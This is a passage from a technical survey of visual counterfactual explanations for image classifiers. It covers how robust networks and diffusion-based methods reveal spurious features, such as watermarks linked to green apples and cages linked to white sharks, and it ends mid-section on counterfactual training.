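Confidence in both classes rose at first, which suggests that the early changes added features common to both apes. Only the later changes clearly favoured the chimpanzee. Someone who saw only the final picture could not tell which changes separated the two classes.

### Failures that newer models still show

Robust networks can still assign high confidence to images without visible features of the class. Even the most robust of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested in 2026 did so with noise-like images for most classes. Training on far more data does not solve the problem either. They also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 for a simple description, but searches from noise produced images that scored at least 0.6. The images accepted for a string of random letters varied in as many directions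 as those accepted for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP had no adversarial training, so this result does not show how a robust network trained on as much data would behave.

DAT produces more realistic counterfactuals than RATIO, but its confidence can be worse on pure noise. On CIFAR-100, Yin and colleagues measured how often a random test photograph received higher confidence than a random noise image. The figure was 79% for AT, 78% for RATIO and only 40% for DAT, so the DAT network was usually more confident about noise than about a real photograph, even before any search had altered the noise. DAT did better than RATIO on perturbed outliers with real content, scoring 58% to RATIO's 44% on house numbers.

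DAT's overconfidence can also be worse on larger networks. For one large ImageNet network, the calibration error was 2.7% after AT and 34.7% after DAT. A version of DAT trained on l-infinity perturbations produced grainy images with scattered bright pixels, although its FID of 4.11 was close to the 3.29 of the l2 version, whose images were smooth. Inspecting the images is therefore still necessary when the FID is good.

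Reznik and colleagues found disagreements between people and robust classifiers. Their search used no classifier gradients, so a poor gradient search cannot explain these disagreements. Earlier attempts to make robust networks disagree with each other by changing pixels directly had often produced unrecognisable images. Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator. Its pictures did not always look natural, but people still classified them consistently.

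Their search also shows why one failed run is weak evidence. For each combination of networks and classes, they ran the search eight times and kept the three best pictures. They were still 17 short of the 1,008 pictures they wanted and got the rest from additional runs.

Recent evidence on the other failures is scarcer. Yin and colleagues still used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers for CIFAR-100, so their training set has the same overlap with the classes of people. They did not report results for those classes separately, and their CIFAR-10 examples do not include a change from car to truck.

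## Using counterfactuals to find spurious features

A classifier that has learned a spurious feature can still score well on test images, because they often contain the same feature. It makes mistakes later, on images where the feature and the object occur separately. Counterfactual images can reveal the problem earlier, because the search that generates them adds whatever raises the classifier's confidence, whether or not it belongs to the object.

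Boreiko and colleagues found three spurious features in ImageNet this way. They worked by hand and left an automatic version to later research, but what they did amounts to a procedure:

1. Produce counterfactuals for one target class from many different photographs.
2. Look for an element that keeps appearing and is not part of the object. Check whether it also appears for similar target classes.
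3. Look for the element in the training images of the class and count how many contain it.
4. Insert the element into test images and measure how many more of them the network assigns to the class.

Inspecting counterfactuals and training images only yields a hypothesis about which features are spurious. Inserting a suspected feature into ordinary photographs tests that hypothesis, including on networks that were not used to generate the counterfactuals.

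Maximizing the classifier's confidence tends to produce the same easiest change repeatedly, which can hide other spurious features of the same class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore calls for several different counterfactuals per photograph, each ideally changing a single concept.

### Watermarks on green apples

Counterfactuals for the class "granny smith", a green apple, repeatedly acquired marks that looked like text. One search started from a photograph of a bell pepper, which the robust network had classified correctly with confidence 0.95. The network assigned the final image to "granny smith" with confidence 0.94.

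Almost none of the training images for the class "granny smith" contain ordinary text, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. Of the 1,300 training images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those came from the photo agency iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also have watermarked images, but only "granny smith" seems to have so many with a single kind of watermark.

They then overlaid an imitation iStockphoto watermark on test images. This alone changed the classification of the bell pepper image to "granny smith", with a confidence of 0.65. The table shows the effect on precision and recall on the test set, in per cent, for the robust network and two ordinary ones. Precision is the share of images classified as "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of granny smith images that the network recognises.

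| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 30,000 images, 30 of them granny smiths. On that assumption, the number of other images mistaken for a granny smith rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. The watermark rarely changes a prediction to "granny smith", but the class is so small that a few extra mistakes greatly reduce its precision.

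The watermark also lowers accuracy in general, partly because its lines resemble features of classes such as bow, safety pin and reel. The ordinary ResNet50 lost 13.7 points of accuracy, which is about 4,100 extra mistakes. If these were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, each class would receive about 4, but "granny smith" received 19. For the robust network, the figures are about 2 and 13. The general loss of accuracy therefore does not explain the result, although a different watermark of the same size would have been a better control.

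EfficientNet-B7 was trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million images, as well as ImageNet. Boreiko and colleagues take its result as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks, but the watermarked apple images in ImageNet could be enough to explain it.

### Cages and anglers

Counterfactuals for "white shark" often contained grids. Starting from one photograph of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark entering from the left, while the search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the diver taking the picture. The grids did not appear for tiger sharks or hammerheads, so underwater scenes in general cannot be the cause. It was evidently easier for the search to produce a cage than a shark, but the network may still be able to recognise a white shark without a cage.

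The third case is the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs. Human fingers or even faces appeared in some counterfactuals for "tench". Researchers already knew that people are common in photographs of this class, so the case mainly confirms that the method can recover a known spurious feature. Boreiko and colleagues report no insertion test for cages or people, so the evidence for these features is weaker than for watermarks.

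The network in all three cases was trained with AT but without an outlier term. Augustin and colleagues show a similar failure for RATIO. When they changed an outlier image to raise their Restricted ImageNet networks' confidence in "fish", a human figure appeared. They give the same explanation, that training photographs of fish often include the angler.

This example is an exception to Augustin and colleagues' claim that outlier training stops spurious features from changing the classifier's confidence. Robust training limits only the effect of small changes. Adding a person, a cage or a line of text is a large change, so a robust network can still respond strongly to these clearly visible features, even when they don't belong to the class.

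The outlier term can weaken such a feature only if the outliers contain it. Take an invented case in which a certain pose always accompanies a fish among the inliers but also occurs among the outliers. For an image that shows only this pose, the formula for the best output of a network trained on equal numbers of inliers and outliers gives the following confidence in "fish", with the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet:

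| How common the pose is among outliers | Best confidence in "fish" |
|---|---|
| A tenth as common as among inliers | 0.92 |
| Equally common | 0.56 |
| Ten times as common | 0.19 |

The outliers for Restricted ImageNet include many pictures of people, but perhaps few who look like anglers. The searches also went up to an l2 distance of 21, three times the outlier radius used in training. The paper does not test either explanation.

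### Searching all of ImageNet

Making and inspecting counterfactuals for 1,000 classes would take a long time. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, made the search faster by splitting each logit into parts. They used the robust ResNet50 in which Boreiko and colleagues had found the watermarks. Its second-to-last layer produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and the logit of a class is a weighted sum of them. For each class, principal component analysis finds the independent directions in which these weighted numbers vary most across the training images. The logit of class $k$ then becomes

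$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. One component of "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images for that class.

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and used 200 steps of Auto-PGD to maximise the component's contribution within an l2 distance of 30. The resulting image is not a counterfactual of any photograph, but it needs a robust network for the same reason that counterfactuals do. Because the starting image is plain grey, any bird feeder that appears comes from the network.

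For each class, they made such pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten to which the network gave the highest confidence. A person then viewed each picture alongside the five training images with the largest contributions and their Grad-CAM heatmaps. The component counted as spurious if the picture and the training images mainly showed a feature other than the class object and the heatmaps highlighted that feature. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

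Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. To find real photographs where this happens, they ranked the nine million pictures in OpenImages by the component's contribution. The classifier labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. It also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

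Spurious ImageNet, built from these searches, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features, and none of them contains the class object. A network's score is its AUC, which here is the chance that it assigns the class higher confidence on a real test image of that class than on a photograph showing only the feature. A network that ignores the feature should score 1.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
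|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used for the search | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| Another robust ResNet50 | 57.9 | 0.651 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| EVA-G, trained on larger datasets | 89.8 | 0.919 |

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the spurious features come mainly from the training set, since these features also affect ordinary networks. Their selection of photographs explains part of this effect, because they accepted a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers, three of them ordinary, predicted the class. However, they used none of the ordinary networks in the table for this selection, and those networks still score well below 1.

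A network can have a high AUC for a class and still misclassify most images that show only the spurious feature. One ConvNeXt-L network scored 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, yet it classified more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills, with only slightly less confidence than it had for real quills. The result for "puck" was worse, as the network classified all 75 photographs without a puck as "puck". The puck is tiny or not visible in the training images, so the network had learned the players and the rink instead.

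ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it teaches a network to classify these objects separately, which probably explains part of the improvement. Outliers that show the spurious object by itself might have a similar effect, but the comparison includes no network trained with an outlier term.

Neuhaus and colleagues also use the split logit to correct the classifier without retraining, a method they call SpuFix. It removes a spurious component's contribution to the logit when that contribution is positive. Suppose an image of an empty feeder has a "hummingbird" logit of 7, of which 6 comes from the feeder component. SpuFix lowers the logit to 1, so if the next-highest logit is 4, the classifier predicts that class instead. On the robust network, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to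 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For the ordinary ResNet50, the AUC rose only from 0.851 to 0.860.

Neuhaus and colleagues had used the same components to help choose the test photographs, so they also collected ten new photographs for each of three features without using any network. SpuFix reduced mistakes from 6 to 3 for bird feeders, from 8 to 4 for the canal scenes associated with gondolas, and from 7 to 0 for American flags, which the network had misclassified as flagpoles.

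*SpurLens* (2025) extended the search to language models that accept images. It used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible spurious features for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, then measured how much better five models, all since superseded, recognised the object when a feature was present. For tench, the largest gap was 18 percentage points for LLaVA 1.6, with fishing rods, and 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, with reeds. Taking the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some gaps will be large by chance. The method also tests only the suggested features. A language model may well suggest fishing rods for tench, but it is much less likely to suggest an agency's watermark for apples.

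### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

A robust network is less useful for finding spurious features if robust training itself increases reliance on them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it often does. They reason that an attacker has to divide a limited budget among the features a classifier uses, so a classifier that uses more features is harder to attack.

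Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are both +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier gives the same output on every training image whether it uses only the core feature, with a weight of 1, or both features, with a weight of 0.5 each. An l2 attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon$ if the classifier uses only the core feature, but by only $0.71\epsilon$ if it uses both. For an l1 attack of the same size, using both features reduces the shift from $\epsilon$ to $0.5\epsilon$.

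An l-infinity attack can change both features by $\epsilon$ at once, so using both does not make the model more robust. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of one third on it alone is enough, and the attack shifts the output by only $\epsilon/3$. The theory therefore predicts that l1 and l2 training increase reliance on spurious features, while l-infinity training does so only when those features are larger than the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits a spurious background better than a spurious colour.

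Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half of them trained with l2 and half with l-infinity perturbations. They used ImageNet-9, which has images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten l2 networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the backgrounds were random instead of from the same class, but only five of the ten l-infinity networks did. A ResNet50 trained with an l2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. This is an extreme case, because training with that radius had already lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 75.8% to 56.1%.

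In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. When the test images broke this pattern, accuracy fell more for all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained networks than for the ordinary networks. The results agree with the theory for l2 training, but the evidence for l-infinity training is mixed. In some tests with wider networks, l-infinity training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

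A spurious feature can also make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images red in half of the CIFAR-10 classes and most images green in the other half, then trained networks on them with standard training. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted in the same pattern.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the conclusion that adversarial training can make networks less reliable when spurious features change. *Corner Cases* (2025), however, cites a ranking of ImageNet images by their spurious cues, which showed that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

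The watermark results suggest that the data matter. The ordinary ResNet50 gained 19 false granny smith predictions and the robust one 13, so AT did not create this weakness and does not appear to have made it worse. On Spurious ImageNet, however, the robust ResNet50 did worse, with a mean AUC of 0.630 against 0.851 for the ordinary one. But this comparison puts the robust network at a disadvantage because its own components were used to rank the photographs, and its lower accuracy probably also reduces its confidence on real examples.

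The other robust ResNet50 was not used to choose the photographs, and it still scored only 0.651. However, it is not a fully independent check, because it may be the network from which the first was fine-tuned, whose accuracy is also 57.9%. A fair comparison would test robust and ordinary networks on photographs chosen without using either kind.

The spurious features most likely come from the training images, and AT, at least with l2 perturbations, probably gives some of them more weight, especially backgrounds. This makes a robust network a sensitive detector of spurious features, but its counterfactuals can exaggerate how much an ordinary network relies on them. The insertion test should therefore use the network that will make the decisions. Replacing an ordinary network with a robust one to get better explanations could also make the decisions depend more on backgrounds. It is unknown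 whether an outlier term would reduce this effect, because neither comparison included one.

### What saliency maps would have found

A saliency map marks the regions of an existing image that matter most for the classifier's answer, so it can reveal a spurious feature only if the image contains that feature. Watermarks appear on 90 of the 1,300 granny smith images, so a random sample of ten has a 49% chance of including none. Even in a watermarked image, the text may lie across the apple, and the map would then highlight the apple, just as it would for a classifier that ignores watermarks.

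To find the cages with saliency maps, someone would need maps for photographs that show a cage. The counterfactual search started from a photograph of a coral reef without a shark or cage, and Boreiko and colleagues see this as an advantage over saliency maps. The anglers would have been easier to find with saliency maps, because they appear in a large share of the tench photographs and a map can separate a face from a fish.

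In a more systematic test, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on artefacts they had planted in the images. They then tested attribution methods (which include saliency maps), concept-based explanations, and rankings of influential training images. None worked well when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms for networks that did not rely on the artefact.

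*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some of these methods more favorably. It also compares explanations from networks that rely on a spurious signal with those from networks that do not. In practice, someone checking a network seldom has a version without the spurious dependence to compare it with.

Counterfactual images, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, might miss some of the same artefacts. If a search blurred the background slightly, a viewer could easily overlook the change. Eucalyptus leaves around a koala are plainly visible but look so natural that a viewer may not think of them as foreign.

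Neuhaus and colleagues also used heatmaps to confirm what their generated pictures showed, while an earlier search by Singla and Feizi relied mainly on heatmaps. That search found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but it did not require a feature to be harmful. It found none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird" and "tench". The cause may be the choice of neurons rather than the heatmaps, because Singla and Feizi examined only five individual neurons per class, and these often responded to nearly the same images.

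## Explaining a classifier that is not robust

Most image classifiers in use have had no adversarial training, partly because it lowers accuracy. A counterfactual search on such a network produces almost invisible changes. Searching on a robust substitute instead explains the substitute's decisions, which may differ from the original network's. In the watermark tests, for example, the robust ResNet50's accuracy on unaltered images was 29 percentage points below EfficientNet-B7's, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least 29% of those images.

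In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real data of the target class, and faithful if it fits what the classifier has learned. They point out that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a plausible counterfactual is not necessarily a faithful one.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* groups earlier methods by whether they use robust classifiers, restrict the permitted edits, rely on generative models or combine these approaches. Retraining the classifier is another option. Each has a cost in faithfulness:

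| Approach | Source of visible features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a robust substitute | The substitute | It decides differently |
| Restrict the edits, for example to swapping regions between photographs | Real photographs | Other features cannot appear |
| Search through a generative model | The generator and the classifier | The generator adds or removes features |
| Add a robust classifier as a guide | The guide, the generator and the classifier | The picture shows what the guide has learned |
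| Retrain the classifier | The new classifier | Its decisions change too |

### Guiding a diffusion model with two classifiers

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, combined a generative model with a robust guide. Their method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels, so information about the target class has to come from the classifiers. It works as follows:

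1. Add noise to the original photograph, up to the halfway point of a 200-step noise schedule. The rough layout survives, but fine detail is lost.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one. Ordinary classifiers have learned only from clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.
3. At this estimate, compute the log-confidence gradients of the explained classifier and the guide, and combine them into one direction, $g_{\text{proj}}$.
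4. Compute the gradient of the l1 distance $d$ between the estimate and the original photograph.
5. Shift the diffusion model's prediction for the next, slightly less noisy image in the direction $g$ below, and draw that image at random around the shifted prediction.

$$g = 0.1\,\frac{g_{\text{proj}}}{\|g_{\text{proj}}\|_2} - 0.15\,\frac{\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|_2}$$

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until no noise remains. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method without this scaling, needed separate tuning for each image.

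The guide is necessary because the explained classifier's gradient achieves little by itself. With a Swin Transformer, an ordinary ImageNet network, the procedure hardly changed the picture. DVCE therefore follows the guide's gradient $w$, but keeps it within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient $v$. The permitted directions form a cone around $v$. If $w$ lies outside the cone, DVCE projects it onto the edge:

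$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2},\qquad g_{\text{proj}}=\langle u,w\rangle\,u$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (3, 4)$, which are 53° apart. Then $w_\perp = (0, 4)$ and $u = (0.87, 0.5)$. $\langle u,w\rangle$ is about 4.60, which gives a projected gradient of (3.98, 2.30), exactly 30° from $v$. A short step in this direction raises the explained classifier's log-confidence 87% as fast as a step of the same length along $v$. A step in the guide's own direction would raise it only 60% as fast. A guide gradient of (4, 1), 14° from $v$, would stay unchanged.

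Augustin and colleagues state that the projected direction always raises the explained classifier's confidence, but their formula gives a direction that lowers it when the gradients are more than 120° apart. For example, $w = (-1, 1)$, at 135°, gives (−0.32, −0.18).

Augustin and colleagues chose 30° by inspecting pictures. Cones of 15° or less often produced no class features, while cones of 30° or more produced them in every example. They took the narrowest cone that worked reliably because a wider one gives the guide more influence.

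"Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations" compares its method, DVCE, with Blended Diffusion and with the l1.5 image-space search by Boreiko and colleagues. To keep FID from rewarding unaltered photographs, the evaluation divides the classes into two groups, takes each image's target class from the opposite group, and compares the results with real images from the target group. Unaltered photographs have an FID of 41.5 on this test. Twenty machine-learning researchers also rated 44 counterfactuals.

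| Method | FID | Confidence | l1.5 distance | Meaningful (%) | Realistic (%) | Subtle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 0.93 | 293 | 62.0 | 34.7 | 45.0 |
| Image-space search | 25.6 | 0.95 | 139 | 48.4 | 24.6 | 50.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 0.83 | 722 | 38.7 | 52.2 | 31.0 |

DVCE's pictures look better than the image-space search's but change the photograph about twice as much. Blended Diffusion's high realism rating is misleading, because some of its pictures look natural but have no features of the target class. All three methods were used to explain the same robust ResNet50, which DVCE can explain without a guide. The comparison therefore measures how much a diffusion model improves the pictures, but doesn't test whether DVCE faithfully explains networks that are not robust.

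### How much the guide contributes

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested DVCE on an untrained classifier, an AlexNet with random weights. They used 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes. In the main comparison, they tried to change each photograph into one of a similar class, such as a cheetah into a leopard. Other classifiers then classified the resulting images. The table gives the percentage assigned to the target class, with and without the robust guide.

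| Judge | Random network, guide | Random network, no guide | ConvNeXt, guide | ConvNeXt, no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| U-Net classifier | 22 | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Swin Transformer | 14 | 0 | 54 | 20 |

The random network had learned nothing about leopards, yet up to 23% of its "explanations" passed as the target class. Nearly all of them disappeared without the guide, so the features came from the guide and not from the diffusion model. This is unsurprising because, on the edge of the cone, the explained classifier's gradient accounts for 75% of the squared length and the guide for 25%. If the larger part is mostly noise, the diffusion model probably removes it and leaves the guide's part visible.

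ConvNeXt, an ordinary trained network, did better than the random one by 13 points with AlexNet as the judge and by 40 points with Swin. So training helped, though how much depends on the judge. Swin may accept images too easily, since adversarial patterns often carry over between networks, and it accepted 20% of ConvNeXt's images even without the guide.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's images but only 5% of ConvNeXt's. An image that passes this check can still combine visible features from the guide with an invisible pattern that changes the decision.

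In DVCE's favour, the guide's features do not automatically carry over when it explains another classifier. The guide was the same robust network that associated watermarks with green apples. Text appeared when DVCE explained that network, but not when it explained Swin or ConvNeXt. Augustin and colleagues also tried three robust guides, and the pictures varied about as much between guides as between random seeds. One guide's peculiarities are therefore unlikely to determine the result, though the three guides may share features that the explained classifier lacks.

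DVCE also found two new spurious features in ordinary networks. Searches for "bee" produced flowers without a bee, and searches for "tiger cat" produced tiger faces, because the training images for that class include real tigers. The robust guide had learned these features too. Confirming them for the ordinary networks would take an insertion test like the one for watermarks.

### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

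Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, removed the need for a guide. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack but shows the classifier a filtered version of each image. The filter $F$ adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it again, which also erases the fine-grained patterns that attacks usually exploit. The search minimises

$$L\big(F(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\, d(x',x)$$

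where $L$ is the classification loss for the target class $y'$ and $d$ is the l1 or l2 distance from the original $x$. The attack takes 50 steps of projected gradient descent without a fixed budget. The classifier's weights stay the same, but the attack has to make changes that survive the filter.

Filtering can also alter parts of the picture unrelated to the decision, such as the hairstyle when the intended change is a smile. ACE therefore marks the pixels that changed most, enlarges the marked area slightly and runs the denoising again, while repeatedly restoring the original photograph outside that area.

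On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ACE was used to explain a DenseNet121 classifier trained without adversarial training. With the l1 distance, ACE had an FID of 1.27 for changes to smiles and 1.45 for changes to apparent age, compared with 3.17 and 4.15 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method from the same group. Jeanneret and colleagues report that their searches changed the classifier's decision at least 95% of the time, but a later comparison lists 84.3% and 77.5% for the l2 version on these two tasks.

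The filter makes ACE prone to omitting features that the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on a faint texture, the filter removes that texture from the classifier's input, and the search has to find another change. The resulting counterfactual explains the classifier and filter together, which may respond to different features than the classifier alone.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave some features out of the explanation. They split the classifier's internal representation into causal and spurious parts and penalise changes to the spurious part, although they acknowledge that the classifier may rely on it. This suits a user who wants advice about meaningful changes, but it would hide spurious features, such as the watermark on the apple, from someone checking the classifier.

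### Refinement at one noise level

ACE is slow because each attack step runs through several denoising steps. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo et al., 2026) avoids this by staying at one noise level. It mixes 60% of the original image with 40% noise and adjusts this mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a generative model called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a clean image in one step. The classifier's gradient at that image determines the next adjustment.

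FiRe uses two masks to limit where the picture can change. At each step, it finds the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, averaged over 20 slightly altered copies, and keeps the largest connected region. The first mask covers all the regions selected so far. The noisy mixture can change only there, so later steps can continue earlier edits. The second mask covers only the current region, has soft edges and controls which changes appear in the clean image. The search stops once confidence in the target class reaches 0.85.

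Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on CelebA, on the sharper CelebA-HQ, and on removing pacemakers from CheXpert chest X-rays. Their strongest baseline was MaskDiME, an earlier 2026 method from some of the same researchers. The table gives FID.

| Task | DiME | ACE, l1 | MaskDiME | FiRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 3.17 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CelebA, age | 4.15 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 18.10 | 3.21 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
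| CelebA-HQ, age | 18.7 | 5.31 | 4.43 | 3.02 |
| CheXpert, pacemaker | 51.7 | – | 22.0 | 17.4 |

FiRe changed the decision in at least 99.9% of cases. It produced 1,000 counterfactuals for the CelebA smile task in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with an eighth of the computation. These figures exclude training Pixel Mean Flow, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors for CelebA.

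The results depend heavily on the noise level. On CelebA-HQ smiles, a mixture with 20% noise changed the decision in 87.3% of cases, with an FID of 1.98. Using 80% noise changed nearly all decisions but raised the FID to 12.6.

FiRe's FID is low partly because it stops early. Without early stopping, the success rate on CelebA-HQ smiles stayed at 99.9%, but the FID rose to 3.47, which is worse than MaskDiME's. Small edits lower the FID, so this difference is weak evidence of which method better explains the classifier. Early stopping also weakens the effect on the classifier. On COUT, which measures how strongly an edit shifts the classifier's output, FiRe scored 0.57 on CelebA smiles and MaskDiME scored 0.87.

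The masks may also introduce omissions. An ordinary network's gradient often highlights regions that the network does not use for the given image, and keeping only the largest connected region could exclude a feature made up of small, scattered parts.

### Generators that start from the target class

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, to compare classifiers. Starting from the prompt "a photograph of" a class $y$, they adjust the initial noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt to maximise

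$$\hat p^{\,f}_y(x)-\hat p^{\,g}_y(x)$$

the difference between the confidences of two classifiers, $f$ and $g$. The resulting pictures show what one classifier accepts as $y$ and the other rejects. When $f$ was an adversarially trained vision transformer and $g$ an ordinary one, objects kept their shape but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust network evidently relied more on shape and the ordinary one more on texture.

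Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and found mistakes that come from class names. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon" and stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge". They then found real photographs online that caused the same mistakes. CLIP also labelled 14% of the viaducts in the ImageNet validation set "steel arch bridge". The real photographs are strong evidence because no generator influenced them.

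DiG-IN can also produce counterfactuals for a single classifier. It reconstructs the photograph from a caption, replaces the original class name in the caption with the target, and then adjusts the picture to raise the classifier's confidence while penalising changes to the background. In a user study, people preferred DiG-IN's pictures in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's.

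However, the caption already contains the word "cat" before the classifier affects the image, so Stable Diffusion can draw the ears by itself. The DVCE paper criticized another method for this, arguing that class information should ideally come only from the classifier being explained. The background penalty also discourages features such as the angler behind a tench, although DiG-IN has a separate procedure that looks for spurious features by changing individual neurons' activations.

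Zaher and colleagues start from a real image of the target class. A StyleGAN generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, draws a path of latent codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ from the original image to the target example and first makes it as smooth as possible by minimising

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

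Here $g$ is the generator, $h_k$ the output of layer $k$ in a robust network, $w_k$ a weight that corrects for the layer's size, and $\delta t = 1/T$. Squaring each change penalises sudden jumps. On a path of ten steps, a feature that changes by 10 in one step adds 100 to the sum, while one that changes by 1 at each step adds 10.

After 200 optimisation steps, the method lets the endpoint move and adds the explained classifier's loss, with a weight that grows over another 300 steps. Every 50 steps, it takes the images on the path that are already classified as the target and moves the endpoint to the one closest to the original. This shortens the path while keeping its end in the target class.

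Zaher and colleagues tested the method by explaining ordinary VGG-19 classifiers on images of animals (AFHQ), faces (FFHQ) and plant leaves (PlantVillage). The baselines also search a generator's latent codes, but from a single starting point. REVISE penalises pixel distance, while VSGD uses no distance. RSGD adapts its steps to distances in pixels, and RSGD-C adapts them to distances in the explained classifier's features. The table gives results on AFHQ, with LPIPS measuring the distance from the original.

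| Method | FID | R-FID | LPIPS | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 98 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 92 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 96 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 94 |
| Robust paths | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 95 |

The method's large lead on R-FID is partly due to the method and the score both using a robust network's features, but the method also leads on the standard measures. These results concern realism and closeness. The target example supplies the new features and the robust network determines the initial path, while the classifier influences only the second phase. If a classifier relied on watermarks, a path from a pepper to an apple without a watermark might never show a watermark.

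The robust networks in this section are a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. None of the methods uses a robust vision-language encoder for guidance. DiG-IN uses a CLIP text encoder, but only as Stable Diffusion's standard prompt encoder.

### Training for plausible counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues change the classifier instead of the search. During each round of training, they take some of the training examples, pick a random target class for each, and run a plain gradient search for a counterfactual. The training objective has four parts:

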